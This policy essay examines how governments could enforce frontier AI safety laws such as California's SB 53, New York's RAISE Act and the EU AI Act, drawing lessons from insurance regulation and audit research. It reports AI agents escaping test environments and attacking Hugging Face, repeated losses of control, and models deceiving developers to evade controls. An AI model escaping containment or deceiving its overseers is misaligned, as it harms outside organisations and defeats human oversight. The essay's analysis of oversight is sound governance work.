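SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must also report some incidents short of a catastrophe, but legislators narrowed the list so that several kinds count only if they cause actual harm. For example, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

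OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, because nobody was physically hurt, even though its agents had escaped from a test environment. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether those conditions were met. ZwillGen, a law firm, summarises the definition more broadly, as covering behaviour that "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control, so even specialists may describe the duty differently.

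Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This duty applies even if a company never releases the model. The summaries are confidential, though, so outsiders will have to rely on the office to notice a poor one.

### Counting the enforcers

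Insurance departments have too few examiners for the number of insurers they supervise. Frontier AI would need far fewer examiners, because perhaps a dozen companies in the world train models large enough for these laws to matter, and a team of 20 could follow each of them closely. Hiring that team would be harder, because its members must be able to judge a monitoring system or a test of a model's weapons capabilities, and the companies they would supervise want the same people and can pay them far more.

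| Body | What it can do | Staff for this work |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Subpoena records and sue | SB 53 sets no number; eight lawyers besides the attorney general are named on the OpenAI complaint |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident and risk reports | SB 53 sets no number |
| New York's new office | Receive reports and assess developers from January 2027 | The RAISE Act sets no number |
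| European AI Office | Demand documents, test models, restrict sales and recommend fines | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |

California's attorney general has a staff of several thousand, but most of them work on crime, consumer fraud and other matters unrelated to frontier AI. The eight lawyers on the OpenAI complaint presumably have other cases too. They are a reasonable team for a lawsuit, but lawyers can't tell by themselves whether a company tested a model properly. The Criterion AI, a blog, reports that the legislature has considered a bill requiring the office to build AI expertise, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta was going ahead without waiting for the bill.

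The Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes. It is a sensible place to send an urgent warning that a model has escaped, but it is less obviously suited to assessing a technical argument that a model is safe, and it can't fine a company for a bad argument. From 1 January 2027 it must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident data. This will give outsiders a first idea of how often companies use the reporting system, though a low number could mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident or poor reporting.

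New York put its office in a more promising agency, the Department of Financial Services, which already has a cybersecurity division with a record of penalising insurers. The department can charge AI developers for the office's running costs, which should partly protect the office from budget cuts. But the attorney general will bring the lawsuits, so the staff who understand the reports will have to persuade the attorney general to act on them.

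The AI Office has the largest known staff and the strongest powers. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and a company risks a fine just for sending it incomplete information. A panel of independent scientists can warn it about dangerous models. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks from the most powerful models. But many of its staff work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so the number who supervise frontier developers is well below 125.

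The EU's 27 member states add little capacity to enforce frontier safety policies, because the AI Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission. National authorities will enforce most of the act, but they will mainly check how companies use AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities. Many missed the deadline, and naming an authority doesn't give it a budget. A country with no working authority leaves a gap in the oversight of those uses, but this doesn't weaken the Commission's ability to act against OpenAI.

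New York's law is the clearest copy of SB 53 so far, and legislators in several other states proposed related bills in 2026. A state that copies California's text gets a penalty that its attorney general can seek, but no one who can evaluate a model. The copy might still be useful if states share their evidence. It is also less necessary than it looks, since at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

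### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. This was very quick compared with enforcement by insurance departments, none of which appears to have issued a public finding based on the AI bulletin in almost three years.

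The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The unfair competition law prohibits almost any kind of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. He says OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, and "losing control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have.

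Bonta's allegations include that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. If a court agrees, companies will learn that a published safety promise can create liability even when no law specifically requires the promise. They might then keep their promises or make vaguer ones.

A subpoena can also produce little at first. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An insurance examiner, by contrast, can walk into a company's office during business hours and ask for the files. Bonta can ask a judge to enforce his subpoena, but that takes time, and his staff have to know what to ask for.

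OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out is a weak defence, because other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but it is fair to ask why the state has sued only one developer. The only reason may be that the attack involving OpenAI was the best documented.

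Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he describes. The penalty for each violation of the unfair competition law is only $2,500, although courts can count thousands of violations. A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge who required OpenAI to prove that its test environments were secure would impose the kind of adequacy duty that legislators left out of SB 53. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 itself.

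More cases could follow. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said the agency was considering taking AI companies that ignore state rules to court, according to Schroeder (2026), in *AI Companies That Violate State Rules Will Be Taken to Court*. He gave the example of professional licensing, where "there is no AI exception", so the warning seems to be aimed at cases such as a chatbot that practises medicine. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. But Chopra also said that without enforcement it is hard to tell whether a company's idea of self-regulation is good enough, and that concern applies to safety policies too.

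### Europe's first cases

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and was using them by October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The office was therefore also questioning companies that had not reported an attack.

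The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. These would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

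The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both attacks happened during tests. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models that it had not released. Legal experts raised this problem in October. But the exemption has a sound purpose, because researchers could hardly study a dangerous ability if the law treated every experiment as a finished product.

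People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The act's wording gives this some support, because providers of the most powerful models must deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The companies can answer that the duty applies only to models already on the market, and that an experimental successor is a different model.

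The act's usefulness against the accidents of 2026 will probably depend on whether the exemption covers these tests. If it does, a developer could run its most dangerous models in a badly secured laboratory for months and have to explain itself to the Commission only after releasing one. California avoids part of this difficulty because SB 53 covers internal use and the laws cited on the front of Bonta's complaint don't depend on a release. California may therefore have the clearer claim, even though its penalties are small. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover, but it first has to establish that the act applies.

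### The White House Accord

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. Instead, after a series of break-ins by AI models, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of several AI companies on 29 September 2026. The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models. It is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

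On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so unless they arrive early, the auditors will start work a month before there are agreed standards to test against. That may not matter much, since an auditor needs several weeks to learn how a company works.

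The accord appears to carry no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, but the government can apply some pressure indirectly. Days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action against AI companies over product safety, and it can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The White House can embarrass a company, and a firm that wants federal contracts has reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

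The administration has been inconsistent about punishment. In October its AI task force warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November it urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months, because fear of punishment might discourage reporting. There is a reasonable case for this, since California sued OpenAI after it disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and other companies may now be less willing to report. But leniency works best when a regulator checks that the company fixed the problem it reported, and the accord gives that job to auditors the companies hire.

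### Should states be allowed to enforce these laws at all?

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote several letters opposing the proposal, arguing that states need to be able to respond because AI changes so quickly, according to his office. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the proposal.

The Trump administration kept trying to block state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can make legislators hesitate, as can direct pressure from the White House. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed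 a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans, and the bill failed.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national framework. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products. An insurer can sell different policies in Ohio and Texas, but an AI developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. The strictest state may therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote in that state.

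Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has offered nothing comparable to replace them. Newsom defended SB 53 partly by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, and Chopra has little confidence that federal regulators would enforce one. The burden on companies is also modest so far. SB 53's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York copied enough of it that a company can probably use nearly the same documents in both states, which is an advantage of a template even when the states that copy it have few people to enforce it.

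SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting. The law also overrides new local rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so California evidently accepts the case against a patchwork of rules, at least within the state.

A court could weaken these laws even if Congress does nothing. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws. These arguments might be less persuasive against SB 53, since most of the large developers had published safety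 policies before any law required them to. A judge who accepted the speech argument could still strike down the duty to publish a framework while leaving the older laws on fraud and nuisance in place.

Bonta's case against OpenAI might survive such a ruling, but a federal law could end both kinds of enforcement if Congress wrote it broadly enough. If Congress also funded a federal agency with engineers, a right to inspect test environments and the power to impose large fines, that agency could check these companies better than eight lawyers in California. If Congress only stopped the states from acting, the companies would keep their published policies, but American officials would have to ask the companies' own auditors whether those policies had been followed.

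## What can stand in for missing examiners?

A government short of public examiners can rely on the companies' own auditors, share specialists with other governments, hire contractors, give its few staff better software, or rely on a stricter jurisdiction to change a company's behaviour everywhere. Private lawsuits also help, but only where victims can notice and prove a breach.

### Sharing reviewers between states

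American insurance departments already share a team that reviews pricing models. The NAIC began setting it up in 2018. The next year it drafted a standard agreement for states to sign, developed a review method with a consulting actuary and set up a confidential database (NAIC 2025). By April 2022 the team had five specialists and an administrator. *Increasing Speed to Market* (NAIC 2022) counts 60 reviews for 2021–22, of which 46 covered ordinary generalised linear models and two covered neural networks. The NAIC doesn't publish the list of states that have signed up, so outsiders can't tell how many use the team.

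The service is free. A regulator first looks in the database for an existing report on the model. If there isn't one, the regulator collects the insurer's documents and requests a review, and the team replies within two working days with a date. The team's report covers whether the insurer has documented the model well enough for anyone to evaluate it, and which parts deserve a closer look. The state then questions the insurer, and the team can help assess the answers. Every state that has signed the agreement can read the report.

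These details come from a 2025 draft of the team's manual. Regulators adopted the manual that autumn, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). The draft mostly limits the team to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors active in at least ten states. No state can have more than two initial reviews a month. Departments often sign the agreement as a precaution, for example in case their own modelling expert resigns, which suggests that their in-house expertise is limited.

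The team doesn't test whether a model's results track race or another characteristic that insurers may not use, which is the hardest question in the AI bulletin. It also doesn't recommend approval or rejection. Both limits are reasonable because state laws differ and the NAIC has no authority to enforce them. But a department without an actuary could receive an excellent technical report and not know what to do with it. The team also reviews only pricing models that insurers file with the state, so a model that wrongly refuses claims falls outside its work.

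A report written for one state may not fit another. A model that works well nationally can work badly in one state, so the NAIC wants insurers to show results for the state where they are filing. The team will compare two states' versions of a model only if it has time within 30 days of the request.

### Sharing authority

States can pool decisions as well as advice. In 2006, after three years of lobbying, a compact for approving life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care products reached the 26 members it needed (Insurance Journal, 2006). An insurer can file such a product once with a central commission instead of separately in each member state. The compact doesn't cover property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies.

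Pooled authority can conflict with state law. In 2020 Colorado's Supreme Court considered a life insurance policy that excluded suicide for two years. The compact's standard allowed this, but Colorado's statute allowed only one year. The court held that the legislature could not let the commission override a state statute. Pooled advice avoids that problem because each state still makes the decision.

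Joint examinations are another option and have changed what insurers do. From about 2011, groups of states examined how large life insurers used a federal list of deaths. Several insurers had used the list to stop annuity payments to dead customers, but not to find dead customers whose families could claim on a life policy. In 2012 MetLife agreed to pay the states $40 million and to match its policies against the list. Many families didn't know a policy existed, so they were unlikely to complain. This is one of the best precedents for examining AI, because the problem lay in how the companies used data, and an examiner reading one claim at a time could have missed it.

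States can also examine a supplier that serves many insurers. In 2024 an NAIC working group was examining eight national advisory organisations, which supply insurers with data and standard policy wording, according to Mayer Brown. Regulators are developing a similar approach to AI model vendors. In spring 2026 they advanced a framework for companies that provide pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection services, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Examining one widely used claims model could be as useful as dozens of examinations of the insurers that bought it.

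Pooling suits frontier AI even better than it suits insurance, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere and one good examination could serve every government. In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, though they needed the companies' permission. Governments with legal powers would also have to protect trade secrets when they share results. They could follow the NAIC's agreement, which relies on state laws that let regulators exchange confidential records and require recipients to keep them secret.

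### When every state waits

Sharing gives each state a reason to let another do the work. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that each of $n$ states gains $b$ if anyone examines an insurer, and that a state which does so pays $c$, which is less than $b$. Each state would act if it were alone, but would rather benefit from someone else's examination. If the states decide independently and all follow the same strategy, each waits with a probability that makes waiting and acting equally attractive. The chance that nobody acts is then:

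$$P(\text{nobody examines})=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If an examination costs $200,000 and is worth $300,000 to each state, two states will both fail to act about 44% of the time. With 25 states, the chance that none acts rises to about 66%, even though the examination would be worth $7.5 million in total. Each state acts less than 2% of the time because it has 24 others to rely on.

Insurance commissioners are less isolated than this. They meet several times a year and can agree on a lead state. Each department also has a coordinator for multistate work, whose responsibilities the NAIC clarified in 2025, according to its annual report. If 25 states split the $200,000, each would pay $8,000. It is unclear how often departments wait for each other, but the risk probably grows when one regulator is much stronger than the rest, because the others have an obvious candidate to wait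 for. In frontier AI, governments may wait for California or the European Commission.

In Diekmann's model, the chance that nobody acts falls towards zero as the cost of acting, $c$, does. A state that can bill the insurer for an examination therefore has much less reason to wait for another state to do it.

### Contractors paid by the insurer

States commonly charge the cost of an examination to the company, which lets a department hire examiners without a larger budget. Delaware does this on a large scale. In 2020 its insurance department had 107 employees and 131 contract staff, according to the NAIC's staffing tables. The contractors included 32 financial examiners and 13 market conduct examiners, who raised Delaware's total of market conduct examiners from two to 15, more than Illinois or Pennsylvania had on staff.

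Most states made little use of contract examiners for market conduct. Delaware and Minnesota had 26 of the 41 nationwide.

Consultants paid from a department's own budget are easier to lose. Maryland's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 cuts $700,000 for back-up help for the insurance regulator's actuaries and ends $250,000 of spending on reviews of insurers' cybersecurity plans, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Maryland has adopted the AI bulletin and is one of the states piloting the NAIC's questions. Its own staff may take over the work, so the cuts don't mean that Maryland has stopped checking.

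Billing the insurer creates a different problem, because a contractor who charges by the day earns more from a longer examination and the department has little financial reason to object. Washington's limit on examiners' pay controls the daily rate but not the number of days. The contractor's firm may also advise insurers, or hope to, and so may not want to offend them. A department can reduce these risks by agreeing on a scope and budget in advance and refusing firms with recent insurance clients, although a strict ban on such firms could exclude most of the people who understand the business.

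Someone at the department must also be able to supervise the contractors. Delaware had one market conduct supervisor and two staff examiners for its 13 contract examiners. That may be enough when the contractors are counting late payments. But if a contractor reports that a pricing model is fair because its predictions are accurate on average, an official who doesn't understand that such a model can still be unfair will accept the wrong answer. Contractors also take their experience with them when they leave, so a department may pay several times for contractors to learn the same thing.

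For frontier AI, hiring contractors could solve the pay problem, because a public agency could pay a specialist's market rate for three months even if it couldn't pay it permanently. Independence would be harder to secure, because evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already work with OpenAI and could lose access if they wrote a harsh report.

### Auditors chosen by the company

A contract examiner works for the regulator even when the company pays the bill. A company normally chooses its own auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire a different one the next year. The companies that joined the White House Accord are due to hire auditors on roughly these terms.

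*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make such audits more trustworthy. It defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of whether the developer follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover models the company uses only internally and how managers make safety decisions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, auditors might have checked whether OpenAI's test environments were secure.

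Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, which implies that no audit available now can rule out serious deception by the company, as an AAL-4 audit could.

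Depending on the level of audit, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, its training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They might also interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise records that the auditors are not allowed to read. A summary is less reassuring because the auditors would have to trust it.

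The proposed rules on independence are fairly strict. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which Congress created after Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

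Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them change, and the same rule would make sense for insurers' AI systems. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could profit from more audits, but their experience also puts them in a good position to know where access falls short.

Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company "urgently explored". A randomised trial in India shows why payment deserves this attention.

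### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who sent the results to the regulator. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers arranged independent measurements and found that the true figure was 59%. Many audit readings clustered just below the limit.

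The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly but had lacked a reason to do it. Plants in the reformed group cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from a regulator that could close them.

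The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. It also concerned a quantity that a second technician can measure, whereas an AI auditor has to judge whether a safety argument is convincing, and two honest experts may disagree about that. Frontier AI companies are much more visible than a textile factory in Surat, so their auditors may worry more about their own reputations.

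Governments could still copy much of the design. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first auditor's tests or reread some of the same logs. Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do the work, but the public body could at least rotate them. Without such changes, an auditor hired under the Accord will have roughly the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors before the trial. Companies may still choose demanding auditors if customers or insurers insist.

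*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a second trial by the same researchers, suggests that adding examiners may achieve little unless a department also knows where to send them and is willing to impose penalties. Gujarat's regulator raised inspections at randomly chosen plants to the legal minimum, which more than doubled the chance of a visit. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst offenders, and the extra visits mostly uncovered smaller violations that it rarely punished.

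### Relying on the strictest jurisdiction

One regulator can sometimes change how a company behaves in places where nobody checks. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the law professor Anu Bradford gives five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a market too valuable for companies to leave, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. It must regulate something that companies can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to its own residents. Finally, the company must find it cheaper or easier to follow one rule everywhere than to follow different rules in each market.

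Apple has done both. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on iPhones worldwide in 2023, since making two versions would have been expensive. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones, it allowed them in the EU but not in the United States, because it could make that change with software and had a lot of revenue to protect.

A company can also move customers out of a strict rule's reach. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company. European rules would otherwise have covered them.

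Insurers file prices state by state, so they can easily follow different pricing rules in each. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar car insurers from using credit scores to set prices, yet insurers use them in most other states. Colorado's tests for unfair discrimination may therefore do little for a driver in Alabama. But an insurer usually keeps its customers' records on shared systems, so New York's cybersecurity penalties may protect people in many states. The effect of one state's oversight on claims models elsewhere probably falls between these two cases, since an insurer can set different rules for each state but may not want to maintain 50 versions.

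For frontier AI, it helps to separate training from release. A developer can't secure a model's weights for Californians alone, and safer training practices and better containment also protect people everywhere. If Bonta wins an order requiring OpenAI to secure its test environments, people well beyond California will benefit.

Release is much easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, and released them elsewhere. A developer could also use stronger filters in one country, or send a safety report to only one regulator. Companies may still use one set of safeguards everywhere for convenience, but a government that relies on this should check which version its residents get.

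### Software for regulators

The NAIC's most direct attempt to save examiners' time with AI is CLARA (Compliance Language Assistant for Regulatory Analysis). It helps regulators find the relevant wording in an insurance contract and decide whether it meets state rules. A small group of states began testing it in August 2025, and the NAIC planned to extend it slowly during 2026. No figures on its accuracy or time savings appear to be public, so there is no good evidence yet on how well it works.

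CLARA compares one text with another, so it can find a missing clause but not an insurer that ignores its own contract. Staff might also come to trust the software too much. A department could test this by adding contracts with known violations and counting how many the software and the reviewer each miss.

Better data could help more with hidden patterns. State regulators have asked home insurers for data by ZIP code, due in mid-2026, to see where cover is expensive or hard to get. A department with two examiners could use the data to decide which companies to look at first. The data won't prove that an insurer discriminates, because fire and flood risks also vary by area.

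As part of the same effort, the NAIC has made a series of training videos on generalised linear models, which it also found useful for market conduct examiners. Its proposed 2027 budget includes $204.1 million in operating expenses for shared expertise, technology and other services.

AI developers produce far more logs than people could read, so regulators will almost certainly need AI to examine them. A small team could use AI to search for signs that an agent left its test environment, then check the suspicious cases by hand. The regulator would first need a legal right to the logs and some assurance that they are complete. It should also be cautious about using a company's own model to investigate that company.

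The table matches each substitute to the step it mainly supplies.

| Substitute | Step it mainly supplies | What the government still needs | Fit with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | Capacity | An official who can decide and act | Good, if governments can exchange confidential results |
| Joint examinations | Capacity and checks | A state willing to lead | Good, because developers sell similar models everywhere |
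| Contract examiners | Capacity | Staff who can supervise them | Fair, but few specialists are independent of the companies |
| Outside auditors | Checks | Control over who chooses and pays them, and a penalty for bad results | Good in principle, but current audits can't rule out deception |
| One strict jurisdiction | Changed conduct | Its own checks on anything companies can vary by market | Good for training and security, weaker for release |
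| Software | Capacity | Access to records and people who can question the output | Promising for searching logs |
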